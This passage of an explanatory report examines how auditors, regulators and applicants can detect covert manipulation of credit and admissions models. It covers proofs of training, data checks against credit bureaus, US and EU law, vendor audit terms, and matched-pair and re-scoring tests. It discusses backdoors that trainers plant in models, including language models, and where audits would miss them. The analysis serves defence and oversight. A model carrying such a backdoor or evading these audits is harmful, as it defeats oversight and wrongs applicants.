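| Tan and colleagues | Directional sharpness on committed data | 89 minutes for VGG-11 | How the trainer arrived at the weights |
| Akgül and colleagues | Every step of the adaptation, and which records it used | 17–31 seconds per step | How the starting model was made, and whether the data are true |
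| Liao and colleagues | Every step of the adaptation | Models of up to 13 billion parameters | The same |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score on the auditor's texts | 41–59 seconds for 1.1–1.5 billion parameters, 131 seconds for 13 billion | The training data and the whole of the training |

Proving an adaptation of 1,000 steps would take roughly five to nine hours at the speed Akgül and colleagues report, and checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second. The trainer and the auditor can derive the choice of records from a shared seed, which controls one source of randomness. The proof allows small approximation errors at each step, which gives the trainer slightly more freedom than an exact proof would.

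Liang and colleagues report times for the main operations in the model, not for a complete proof. Their method amounts to outside testing in which the trainer can't substitute another model or prepare for the questions, so it is useful for measuring how a memo-writing model treats two groups of applicants. Like other outside tests, it would almost certainly miss a backdoor.

### Honest training on dishonest data

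A valid proof of training shows that the model came from the committed data, but not that the data are complete or true. A vendor could delete 4% of group B's repaid loans from its file, commit to what remains, follow the agreed procedure with a seed from the lender, and still produce a valid proof.

Tan and colleagues explicitly assume that a separate mechanism authenticates the dataset, and they exclude attacks in which the provider chooses or forges the data from their threat model. They describe this as the usual assumption in research on proofs of training. Akgül and colleagues call verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the data".

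A proof of training is still useful because it limits where a dishonest trainer can interfere. If the code is sound and the random numbers are fair, any covert influence has to come through the data or the settings. An auditor is more likely to find manipulation there than in the weights, since Goldwasser and colleagues expect manipulation of the data to leave traces.

If a lender doubts only its vendor, the lender can supply the training data itself and commit to the file. The proof then shows that the vendor used exactly that data. If the lender is under suspicion, or the vendor brings its own data, the auditor needs an independent source.

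That source could sign the records. If a credit bureau signed each repayment history, the trainer could prove that every record in its file carried a valid signature, without revealing the records. This would rule out invented borrowers and altered outcomes but not missing borrowers, because a file with 4% of the good loans removed still contains only genuine records. To detect those omissions, the bureau would also have to sign totals, such as how many loans the lender reported each quarter and how many defaulted, and the trainer would have to prove that its file matched them. The system built by Akgül and colleagues can already prove statements about how many records of each kind the training used.

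An auditor can do much of this without signatures by comparing the file with the bureau's records in both directions:

- To find false records, the auditor draws a sample from the training file and looks it up at the bureau. If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 300 will include at least one about 95% of the time.
- To find missing records, the auditor draws a sample from the bureau's list and looks for it in the training file. In a sample of 300 repaid loans from group B, about 12 would be missing if the vendor had deleted 4% of them, compared with 3 if it had lost 1% by accident.

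Samples of this size can reveal a tilt, but are too small to reliably find a backdoor that needs only 25 false records among 500,000. The auditor would need to look up about 60,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding one of the false ones, so it makes more sense for a computer to compare the whole file. A trainer who can only leave out genuine records would probably find it much harder to create a backdoor than to disadvantage a group.

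A college's training file is harder to check. The schools that issued the transcripts can confirm grades, and the registrar can confirm who graduated. But no one outside the college has a record of how a reader rated an essay, so an auditor would have to rely on the original rating sheets, if the college kept them.

Dataset documentation describes where the records came from, which ones the trainer excluded and how it cleaned them. This documentation is only the trainer's word, but it is more useful if the trainer commits to it before training. Akgül and colleagues use a manifest that lists the data sources, the rules for including a record and the hash of the cleaning program, and the proof refers to that manifest. An auditor can test a specific rule such as "all personal loans issued in 2023 and 2024", and a trainer that broke the rule can no longer claim to have meant a different one.

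### Buying computing power or buying expertise

Goldwasser and colleagues considered verified training as a defense against the backdoors they had designed, and raised two objections. The first was that a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, though recent systems have made the extra computation tolerable for small models. The second, which they regarded as more serious, was that verified training suits a customer who knows exactly what calculation to run and lacks only the computers. A customer who is buying expertise can't specify the procedure, and Goldwasser and colleagues left that case to future work.

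A bank without machine learning staff leaves choices such as the definition of a default to the vendor. If the vendor covertly biases one of these choices, a proof will show only that the vendor followed its own instructions.

For many lenders, the best answer is to buy the training code and settings instead of a trained model, then run the training on their own data with their own random seed. With boosted trees, this takes seconds on an ordinary computer and needs no cryptography. The vendor is still paid for its expertise but never handles the weights.

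Someone must still review the instructions, and the lender can hire a second expert with no connection to the vendor to do this. Reviewing them is much easier than inspecting a neural network. ZKBoost's procedure has six settings: the number of trees, their depth, the number of bands per field, the learning rate, λ and γ. If the vendor uses standard published software, the reviewer can spend most of their time on the program that prepares the inputs.

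The vendor could also have tried hundreds of settings and recommended the one that produced the most biased model. To prevent this, the lender can ask for a list of candidate settings, train a model with each one, and choose among the models by a rule it fixed beforehand, such as the highest accuracy on its own held-out data. The list should include a standard training recipe. If the vendor's special steps add almost nothing to the accuracy of that recipe, the lender can leave them out.

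This doesn't work when the vendor mainly contributes data that the lender isn't allowed to see, such as loans pooled from many banks. In that case, a proof of training is the better choice. The lender and its reviewer agree on a standard procedure, the vendor commits to the pooled data, the lender supplies any seed, and the credit bureau helps check the records.

None of these answers applies to a large language model's original training. A lender can't specify that training or afford to repeat it, and current proofs are far too slow for it. If the lender adapts such a model, it can verify the adaptation but has to trust the starting model.

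## What records and checks does the law require of lenders?

US and EU law require lenders to keep certain records and provide certain explanations, and they let some authorities demand documents that an outside tester would never see. Neither requires a lender to commit to its model cryptographically or to prove that the training was honest. Regulators also encourage banks to review their own models. Most of these rules were written to address mistakes and bias, and they vary a lot in how well they work against somebody who is hiding something.

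### Model validation at US banks

On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on managing models with the principles in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. A bank that follows these principles has specialists validate each important model, usually before its first use. The specialists review the design and the choice of data, compare predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring the model. They need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

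Validation could expose a tilt. A validator who reviewed the training data might notice if a vendor had deleted some of group B's repaid loans. The deletions would also make the model overestimate how often group B's borrowers default, which a validator could see by comparing predictions with outcomes for each group. But the agencies don't ask for comparisons by group. They define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and a bank may lose little by refusing some good customers. Validation would probably miss bought approvals, because they are too rare to affect the overall results.

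The agencies mention conflicts of interest between the staff who build models and those who validate them, but not deliberate deception by a developer or vendor. They accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but still call it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and development data. A bank whose vendor withholds this information depends heavily on the vendor's own description of the model.

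The agencies' definition of a model excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A scorecard fitted to past loans counts as a model, but a line of code that refuses everyone from certain districts probably doesn't. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also cover a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. The example lender would be far below that size, lending about $735 million a year if its 49,000 annual loans averaged $15,000.

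Even a large bank doesn't have to follow the guidance. The agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The 2011 guidance wasn't binding either, but it was more demanding. It called for a review of each model at least once a year and for documentation that someone unfamiliar with the model could follow. The new guidance has two sentences on documentation, both about why it is useful.

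The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew other documents at the same time. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists among them its examiners' handbook on models and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, whose appendix covered legal compliance and the bank's safety. The agencies attributed the revision to supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling, and said they wanted to fit the effort to each bank's size and risks. That aim is reasonable for honest banks, since a fixed checklist can produce a lot of paperwork on harmless models, but it also gives a dishonest bank more freedom to choose which records it keeps.

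### Language models and the OCC's framework

The April guidance doesn't cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to choose suitable controls. The guidance therefore covers a simple logistic regression but not a language model that drafts credit memos. Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that the exclusion should be reversed because it leaves banks to govern their least understood systems without rules.

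The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. It includes credit decisions among the uses that examiners may review, but says the framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, shows that some of the framework's sixteen components bear on covert influence. A bank may record where a system came from, protect the integrity of its data and models, and monitor rare but harmful events as well as average performance. Examiners could ask how the bank would notice such events, and at least learn whether anyone there had considered a backdoor.

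Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework contains no enforceable standards and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The OCC's reason is that the technology and its uses are changing quickly, so it intends to update the framework regularly. It also favours a technology-neutral approach, in which AI can worsen existing risks but isn't a separate category of risk. Banks must operate safely and lawfully whatever tools they use.

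Better Markets criticised the framework later that month, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group complained that the OCC had not addressed the risk of models refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason, and had left out the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks. It also said the OCC was inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk category. The framework does leave room for confusion on this. The OCC writes that banks need not define a separate risk appetite (how much risk they will accept) for AI, but according to Morrison Foerster's summary, the board "may establish" one.

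Existing law partly addresses the complaint about unexplained refusals, because it requires lenders to give reasons regardless of what the OCC tells its examiners. It is less certain that examiners will enforce such duties. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

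### Reasons for refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. The lender normally has 30 days to respond, and it can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low. Better Markets points out that the reasons must also be accurate, and argues that regulators should not accept a model's complexity as an excuse.

Regulation B, which implements the act, has an official commentary that describes how a lender can choose the reasons. In one method, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 60 points:

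| Factor | Applicant | Average near the cut-off | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 14 | none |
| Debts | 16 | 16 | none |
| Time in job | 12 | 12 | none |
| Postcode | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Total | 49 | 60 | |

By this method, the lender would give postcode as the main reason. If the vendor had secretly made the deduction for this postcode 12 points too large, the applicant should have scored 61 and got the loan. The applicant couldn't tell this from the letter, but an auditor who collected many letters could count how often each reason appeared for each group, and then look into the deductions for postcode.

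A neural network doesn't assign fixed points to each input, so software has to estimate which inputs mattered most, and two reasonable methods can disagree. A vendor that also supplies this software could hide a deliberate refusal behind an ordinary reason such as high debts. The auditor can check by lowering the debts in the application and running the model again. If the score barely changes, the stated reason was probably wrong, though it may have been an honest mistake.

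Approved applicants receive no reasons, so this duty doesn't help find bought approvals. Regulation B's record-keeping rules are more useful. A lender must keep a consumer's application, and the information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. At the example lender, those records would include about 104 bought approvals at any time. However, the regulation doesn't expressly require the lender to keep the model, which an investigator would need to rerun the applications.

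### Disparate impact after July 2026

Until 2026, federal regulators held that a lender could violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act without intending to discriminate. Under this doctrine, called disparate impact, a practice that looked neutral but disproportionately harmed a protected group was unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Regulation B had referred to the doctrine since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC).

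The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, removed disparate impact from the regulation in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The bureau now holds that the act doesn't provide for disparate-impact liability. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has also ended disparate-impact enforcement.

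The courts may not accept the bureau's reading. Greenberg Traurig considers the question open in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). This was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. State law can also differ, and Leung (2026) lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states that still recognise disparate impact.

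Deliberately tilting a model against a protected group is still illegal under the new rule because it is intentional discrimination, but it is now harder to stop. Suppose an investigator traces a gap at the example lender to its model but can't show that anyone intended it. The lender would have had to justify the model under the old rule, and a tilt that didn't improve accuracy would have been hard to defend. Now the investigator needs evidence of intent, which approval rates alone seldom provide.

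Regulators who no longer look for unequal effects also have less reason to start an investigation. Better Markets argues that disparate-impact analysis is often the only way to detect discrimination through seemingly neutral data. That may be too strong, since an auditor can also inspect the inputs and training data, but an unexplained gap in outcomes between groups often prompts that inspection.

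### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Duties for these systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026), an article in the German trade publication IT Finanzmagazin, now gives the date as 2 December 2027.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is usually the vendor. A bank that builds its own scoring system, or substantially changes one it has bought, becomes the provider. The act as adopted in 2024 contains these requirements:

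| Duty | What it involves | Use against deliberate manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Design choices, the origin and selection of the training data, and test reports dated and signed by those responsible. The provider keeps it for 10 years | Gives an investigator specific claims to check and people to question |
| Data governance | Relevant, representative data with as few errors as possible, and a search for likely biases | Makes it a breach to distort the data, but finding the breach may take outside records |
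| Logging | Automatic records of events during use, usually kept for at least six months | Can help to date a change in behaviour |
| Cybersecurity | Protection against tampering with training data, pre-trained components or inputs | Helps if someone has broken into the vendor's systems |

Six months of logs is a short record for auditing manipulation. It would cover only about 25 bought approvals at the example lender, and many of those borrowers would not yet have had time to default. Other financial rules may require banks to keep logs for longer.

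The cybersecurity duty explicitly covers attempts to manipulate a model through its training data or pre-trained components, so it comes closer than any of the US guidance to naming backdoors. But it mainly concerns attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which doesn't include a vendor that plants a backdoor in its own model. Good protections might still stop a rogue employee if the vendor applies them to its own staff.

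Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the act's requirements. For credit scoring, the provider does this check itself, so it is very weak evidence of compliance when the provider is dishonest, although authorities can punish a false declaration. IT Finanzmagazin puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

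Any outside check is likely to come from public authorities, which for banks are normally the financial supervisors. They can demand the provider's documentation and its training and testing data. They can also demand the source code if they need it to assess compliance and their other checks have proved insufficient. By using these powers, supervisors could do much of what an auditor with outside-the-box access can do.

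Auditors also need to know which group each applicant belongs to. IT Finanzmagazin reports that since July 2026, providers and deployers may exceptionally process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must restrict access to the data, record why they needed it and delete it after the check. Once the data is deleted, a later investigator can't repeat the test on it, so the bank should keep the exact model version, the method and the results.

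In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

### What investigators have found

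Massachusetts' July 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations shows some of what an investigator with legal powers can find. One input to Earnest's refinancing model was the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on federal loans within a few years. The state's attorney general alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Until 2023, Earnest also had a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status.

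The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had trained models on discretionary human decisions, had not tested them adequately for discriminatory effects, and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for their denials. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegations. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to set up a written system for governing its models, with an oversight team, an inventory of its algorithms, regular fair-lending tests and reports to the attorney general's office.

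Outside testers who compared prices on Upstart's website could show that the applicant's college mattered, but they couldn't see how the model used it. In the Earnest case, investigators could identify the specific input and the separate rule about immigration status. That rule was ordinary software rather than a statistical model, so SR 26-2's definition of a model would probably exclude it. A lender could hide a bias in a rule like that, and a review limited to the model would miss it.

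The attorney general didn't accuse Earnest of planting a backdoor or deliberately manipulating its model. The input and the rule were both part of how Earnest openly ran its business. The case therefore shows that legal powers can expose neglected testing and undisclosed rules, but it provides little evidence about whether they would expose something a trainer had carefully hidden. A demand to the lender would also miss anything that only the vendor knew.

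Federal examiners have had similar access. In January 2025, the CFPB reported that some lenders' credit scoring models used more than 1,000 inputs. Its examiners had built alternative models that appeared to reduce the gaps between groups while predicting about as well. The CFPB seems less likely to continue this kind of work now that it no longer uses disparate impact.

Regulators with access to a lender's data can also clear the lender of discrimination. After complaints that the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, gave women worse terms than men, New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants. In 2021 it reported finding no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

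### Records as evidence

Three kinds of record are especially useful to someone who investigates a model months or years later:

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Model card: a short description of a model's purpose, data and performance | What the trainer told the deployer | New tests of the same version, and the original training data |
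| Change log: a list of versions | When each version went live, who approved it and why | The vendor's files and emails, and sudden changes in approval rates |
| Decision log: an entry for each application | The inputs, model version, score, decision and any human override | Applicants' letters, credit bureau records and vendor invoices |

A change log can link a tilt to a person. Suppose group B's approval rate at the example lender falls from 45% to 42% when a new version goes live. With about 5,000 group B applicants in the three months before the change and about as many in the three months after, the fall would be about three times its standard error, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. The investigator can then look up in the change log who approved that version and what reason they gave. The change may have an innocent explanation, such as a reaction to rising defaults, but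 the investigator now knows whom to ask and which test results to request.

A dishonest lender or vendor can leave a change out of the log or invent a plausible reason for a bad decision, so its records are mainly evidence of what it claimed. Even a complete set of documents can describe a model that nobody uses. Similarly, the machines in the Hot Lotto fraud held a different file from the legitimate one.

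The best comparisons use records that the suspect doesn't control. If a vendor charges for each score, its invoices show how many applications the lender submitted. A lender that had deleted 1,330 refusals from its decision log would have paid for 100,000 scores but could show only 98,670 decisions. Some differences will have innocent causes, such as rescored or withdrawn applications, so the investigator needs to know the usual difference. Refusal letters are another independent source, and the example lender sends about 51,000 of them a year. If the lender and the vendor are working together, the letters are more trustworthy than the invoices.

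A log entry made on the day of the decision, especially one fixed by a cryptographic commitment, is harder to tailor to an investigation than a report that staff write after a regulator contacts the lender.

Even false records can help an investigation. Suppose a lender tells its regulator that it considered only one version of a model, but the vendor's files show that a manager compared five and chose the one with the widest gap. The gap alone might have been accidental, but the comparison shows that the manager knew about it, and the false statement suggests that someone wanted to conceal it. The CFPB now looks for this kind of evidence of intent, which outside testing could not have produced.

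### Audit rights over a vendor

A lender may have no legal right to inspect its vendor's files unless the contract provides one. In 2023 the federal banking agencies issued joint guidance on third-party relationships, from choosing a vendor to ending the contract. They wrote that using a third party doesn't reduce a bank's responsibility, and advised banks to consider contract terms on audits, access to information and correcting problems. Like the guidance on models, this guidance is not binding.

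A general right to audit can turn out to mean an annual report on the vendor's computer security, which wouldn't reveal a tilt. For protection against covert influence, a lender should ask for more specific terms:

- **Access.** The lender's auditor may examine the weights, code, training data and logs, in a secure room if necessary.
- **Changes.** The vendor must give notice of every new version, and may not put it into use until the lender has tested and approved it.
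- **Undeclared tests.** The lender may mix test cases with real applications at any time.
- **Retention.** The vendor must keep every delivered version, with its data, settings and random seeds, for long enough to cover the life of the loans.
- **Rejected versions.** The vendor must disclose how many versions it trained and how it chose among them.
- **Subcontractors.** The same terms must apply to any company that supplied data or an earlier model.
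- **Regulators.** A supervisor may use these rights without going through the lender.

The term on undeclared tests is probably the best value, because it costs the vendor almost nothing and reveals no trade secrets. Vendors will most strongly resist giving access to the training data, particularly if the data came from other lenders. The parties could agree on an outside auditor who examines the data and reports only the results.

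Small lenders may struggle to get such terms from a large supplier. Several customers of one vendor could share an auditor, which would lower the cost and give them more bargaining power. They would then all depend on that auditor's competence, so each should still run its own undeclared tests. Even a large bank may not get access to the original training data of a general-purpose language model, and may have to settle for notice of changes and the right to keep using a fixed version.

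Audit rights protect a lender only if it uses them. It could schedule some audits in advance and run others at short notice, so that the vendor can't prepare for all of them. If the lender itself ordered the manipulation, it has no reason to look for it, and only a regulator or another outsider with its own right of access is likely to investigate.

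## How can admissions decisions be checked?

Few of the rules for lenders apply to colleges. The EU's AI Act lists admissions among its high-risk uses, but no American agency routinely examines colleges' selection models the way bank examiners examine lenders' models. Colleges also seldom tell rejected applicants why they were rejected.

Admissions also differ from lending in ways that affect the audit. When a place is sold to one applicant, another applicant loses it and rarely finds out. Selective colleges often don't publish their criteria, so an auditor has no stated rule to compare the decisions with. Colleges also have nothing like a loan repayment record to settle whether they admitted the right applicants.

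### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1980s, St George's, a London medical school, had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places. Geoffrey Franglen, a staff member, wrote a program to choose whom to interview. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) describe it in *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial on the official inquiry. Franglen analysed how staff chose applicants and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program made the whole initial selection.

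The application form didn't ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth. The program then gave women and people from ethnic minorities worse scores, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school offered places to about 70% of the people it interviewed, so at that rate about 40 of the 60 would have received offers.

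Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, discovered the program's bias by chance. Collier (2020) recalls that he had noticed a handwritten number on the forms of applicants he interviewed, and had written to the dean four times about how the school selected students. The one reply he got didn't answer him. In November 1986 he passed the open door of an office where a junior administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. Collier asked Evans to enter one applicant as a white man, and the program gave a score of 19. When Evans entered the same applicant as a woman who wasn't white, the score was 37. Lower scores were better, and Evans told him that the first version would get an interview and the second would not.

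Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of discrimination. In Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament, a minister said that the school accepted the findings and had revised its procedures. The school also offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

Evans had complained internally in 1984. According to a confidential memo that Collier quotes, Evans's manager told him to keep the matter quiet, partly so that Collier wouldn't find out. Before that, a senior committee had reviewed the program and seen nothing wrong. The bias began as a copy of the staff's habits and became covert once people who knew about it kept it from others who were entitled to know.

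The program was far easier to read than a neural network. It took sex and ethnicity as explicit inputs, so anyone who checked the code for discrimination could have found the penalty. This did not protect applicants, because the people able to read the code did not want to object. The commission recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what the program contains, and that no one person have sole charge of any stage.

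The program would have passed two other common checks. Its gradings closely matched the panel's, which looked like successful validation, but a program that copies a biased panel will match it. The school's intake also looked good, since about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Nobody could compare that 12% with the share among applicants, because the form didn't record race, and the commission recommended adding the question. A single matched pair exposed the program, and the same test works on a language model with billions of weights, provided that the tester is allowed to run it.

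### Proving that a place went to the wrong person

The St George's program scored applicants. When many schools fill their places together, as in several American cities, a separate procedure assigns the places using the schools' scores and each applicant's ranking of the schools. The scoring can go wrong even when the assignment works correctly, and vice versa.

Suppose a single school has two places and promises them to the highest scorers. Ana has 91 points, Ben 88, Carla 84, Dev 79 and Ella 75. The school admits Ana but gives Ben's place to Dev. What Ben can find out depends on the cut-off, the lowest score that won a place:

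- If the school publishes no cut-off, Ben knows only that he had 88 points and was refused, which proves nothing.
- If it publishes the true cut-off of 79, Ben can see by himself that the school broke its rule, and so can Carla.
- If it publishes a false cut-off of 90, Ben and Carla will each conclude that they fell short. Dev knows that he got in with 79 but has no reason to complain. Ben needs to compare notes with him.

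Grigoryan and Möller (2024), in *Auditability in School Choice*, turned this kind of reasoning into a measure. Each applicant knows their own ranking, scores and place. For any departure from the announced rule, there is a smallest group of applicants who could prove it by pooling what they know. The auditability index is the size of that group for the departure that is hardest to prove:

index = the maximum, over all sets of applicants and all wrong assignments, of the smallest group that can prove the assignment wrong

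| Rule | How it fills places | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dictatorship | Applicants choose in a known order, each taking the best place left | 2 |
| Immediate acceptance | Each school first admits people who ranked it first, by score, and these admissions are final. Places left over go to people who ranked it second, and so on | 2 |
| Deferred acceptance | Admissions are provisional. A rejected applicant tries their next choice and can displace someone with a lower score, who then tries elsewhere | Everyone |

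The difference is easiest to see with the same five applicants and three schools. North and South have one place each, and West has three.

| Applicant | First choice | Second choice | Score at North | Score at South | Correct place | Place given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | South | 70 | 90 | North | South |
| Ben | South | North | 90 | 70 | South | North |
| Carla | West | North | 80 | 80 | West | West |
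| Dev | West | North | 79 | 79 | West | West |
| Ella | West | North | 78 | 78 | West | West |

Suppose everyone could have had their first choice, but the organiser swapped Ana and Ben. Under immediate acceptance, Ana and Ben can together prove the swap, because Ana ranked North first, so it could not have gone to Ben, who ranked it second.

Under deferred acceptance, the swap might be legitimate. Suppose Carla had ranked North first and West second. She would have displaced Ana at North, Ana would have displaced Ben at South, Ben would have displaced Carla at North, and Carla would have gone to West, which is the result the organiser announced. Dev or Ella could have set off the same chain, so Ana and Ben cannot prove manipulation until all three confirm that they ranked West first. Truthful cut-offs make this worse, because North and South would both publish 90, and Ana and Ben, who each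 have 70 points at the school they wanted, would accept that as an explanation.

Grigoryan and Möller's *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms* (2024) contains a case in which publishing the cut-offs, all the placements and everyone's rankings isn't enough to check the decisions, because the applicants' scores remain private. The result also matters for an auditor who sees only some of the records. An auditor with a random 90% of them has about an 81% chance of holding both records of a particular pair. Under deferred acceptance, a single missing record can hide the hardest cases.

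Reserved places can make an admissions procedure harder to check, depending on whether the school fills them before or after the open places. Suppose a school has 100 places and reserves 20 for low-income applicants. If it fills the reserved places first, it takes at most 22 people to prove any departure from the procedure. If it fills the open places first, it takes at least 81 people to prove some departures.

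Boston, New York and Chicago nevertheless use deferred acceptance, with good reason. It lets families list their true preferences, whereas under immediate acceptance a family that doesn't get its first choice may lose its second as well.

The index also exaggerates the danger from corruption. Nobody gains from the swap in the example. Deferred acceptance gives every applicant the best place they can have without a school passing over a higher scorer who wanted it. So when all the places are full, an organiser who moves a friend to a better place must cause some school to pass over a higher scorer. That person and whoever holds the place can prove this together, but they have to find each other first. An auditor with all the rankings, scores and tie-breaking numbers can detect the change without their help by running the procedure again.

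Much real misconduct is cruder than anything in the theory. Grigoryan and Möller quote the inspector general of Chicago's schools, who audited more than 18,200 elementary admissions for 2016–17 and found that nearly 6,900 failed the audit. Some failures may have been paperwork errors, but some principals knowingly broke the rules, and one had improperly admitted her own four children, a niece and a nephew. Families can also misstate the facts that give them priority. *Selective Verification in Centralized Admissions* (2026) examines which of those claims an authority has to check.

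### Letting applicants check for themselves

Hakimov and Raghavan (2026), in *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, distinguish two things an applicant might want to know: whether the organiser worked out their place correctly, and whether the organiser used the promised procedure at all. In a talk summary, Hakimov describes the second problem as ruling out a corrupt designer who switches the procedure or gives out false information.

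Publishing cut-offs solves the first problem. So does asking applicants about one school at a time, because the applicants learn from the responses as they go. Neither method alone solves the second problem, but Hakimov and Raghavan proved that using them together does, and that the organiser need not reveal anyone else's rankings or priorities. They showed how to do this for immediate and deferred acceptance, and a laboratory experiment strongly supported both solutions.

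Hakimov and Raghavan's result is more encouraging than Grigoryan and Möller's because it lets applicants see what happens during the procedure as well as the final outcome. A city could therefore keep deferred acceptance and make it checkable by changing how it collects preferences, though families would have to respond several times instead of submitting one list. Neither approach detects a false score. If an official raises Dev's score from 79 to 89 before the procedure starts, every later step will still be carried out correctly.

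### Software that rates essays and transcripts

American colleges mostly choose their own students, so the scoring matters more for them. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reports that admissions offices across the country are using AI to help read essays and review transcripts, including at Virginia Tech and the California Institute of Technology. The University of North Carolina says that AI provides "data points" about essays and transcripts and that trained people evaluate every application, according to Fortune (2025). Virginia Tech's Juan Espinoza told Fortune that several other colleges were interested but wanted to see the public's reaction first.

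Virginia Tech used to have two people score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Now, according to the university's *FAQs* (2025), one person and a language model score each essay, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points. People make the final decisions, and the model only confirms a human score. The university says its researchers trained the model, tested it rigorously for accuracy and fairness, and validated it. A separate announcement from Virginia Tech (2025) adds that the research group will keep monitoring it. To check these assurances, an outside auditor would want to know the error rates for each group of applicants and who supplied the scores that counted as correct.

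This arrangement limits what a corrupt trainer could do. If a human reader gives an essay 5 and a backdoor makes the model give it 12, the applicant gets only a second human reading. A bias against a group could do more harm, because the model's score determines which essays get a second reader. Suppose a harsh reader gives 5 to an essay that most people would give 9. An unmanipulated model gives it 9, and the four-point difference brings in another reader. A model that takes two points off that applicant's group gives it 7, so the difference is within the limit and the 5 stands. An auditor should therefore compare how often each group's low human scores go to a second reader, as well as the model's average scores for each group.

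Re-scoring is the most direct check. The auditor takes a sample of essays, removes names and earlier scores, and has other readers or an unrelated model rate them again. No one knows an essay's true score, but an honest scorer shouldn't differ from the second opinion more for one group than for another. If the differences for individual essays have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a tilt of half a point takes

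n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 1.5² ÷ 0.5²

or about 140 essays from each group, for the usual 80% chance of success. At three minutes an essay, a person could re-read all 280 in 14 hours. That is much cheaper than comparing admission rates, because a score carries more information than a yes or no.

To find a few favoured applicants, an auditor has to re-score everyone with a second model. Suppose a college has 40,000 essays and its software secretly adds five points to 20 of them. The auditor flags every essay that the software scored more than 4.5 points above the second model. If the ordinary differences between the models follow a bell curve, this will flag about 54 essays with unaltered scores by chance, along with about 13 of the 20. Human readers can check those 67 essays, and roughly one in five will have an inflated score, compared with one in 2,000 overall. Real differences probably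 include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so the list would be longer in practice.

The two models need to be independent, or they may share a hidden preference. Human readers can share one too. At St George's, the selection panel would have confirmed the program's ratings if it had re-scored the applications. The auditor should therefore also test matched pairs of applications that differ in only one detail, such as the applicant's name or school.

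The software's reading of a transcript is easier to check than its reading of an essay because there is a right answer. An auditor can compare a random sample of the transcript readings with the issuing schools' records.

### Public scrutiny in the United States

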